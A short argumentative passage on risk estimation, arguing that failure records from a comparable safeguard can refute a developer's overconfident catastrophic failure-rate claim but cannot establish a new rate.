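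Records from an imperfectly comparable system can refute a claimed failure rate, even if they could never establish one. For example, a similar safeguard might have allowed one catastrophe in a million uses, while a developer claims a rate of one in a billion for the new one. If the claimed rate applied to both systems, the chance of a catastrophe in those million uses would have been only about 0.1%. The developer would then have to explain why the new safeguard is so much better. I think the objection is correct about numerical estimates of catastrophic risk, where borrowed records are more useful for rejecting overconfident figures than for producing new ones.
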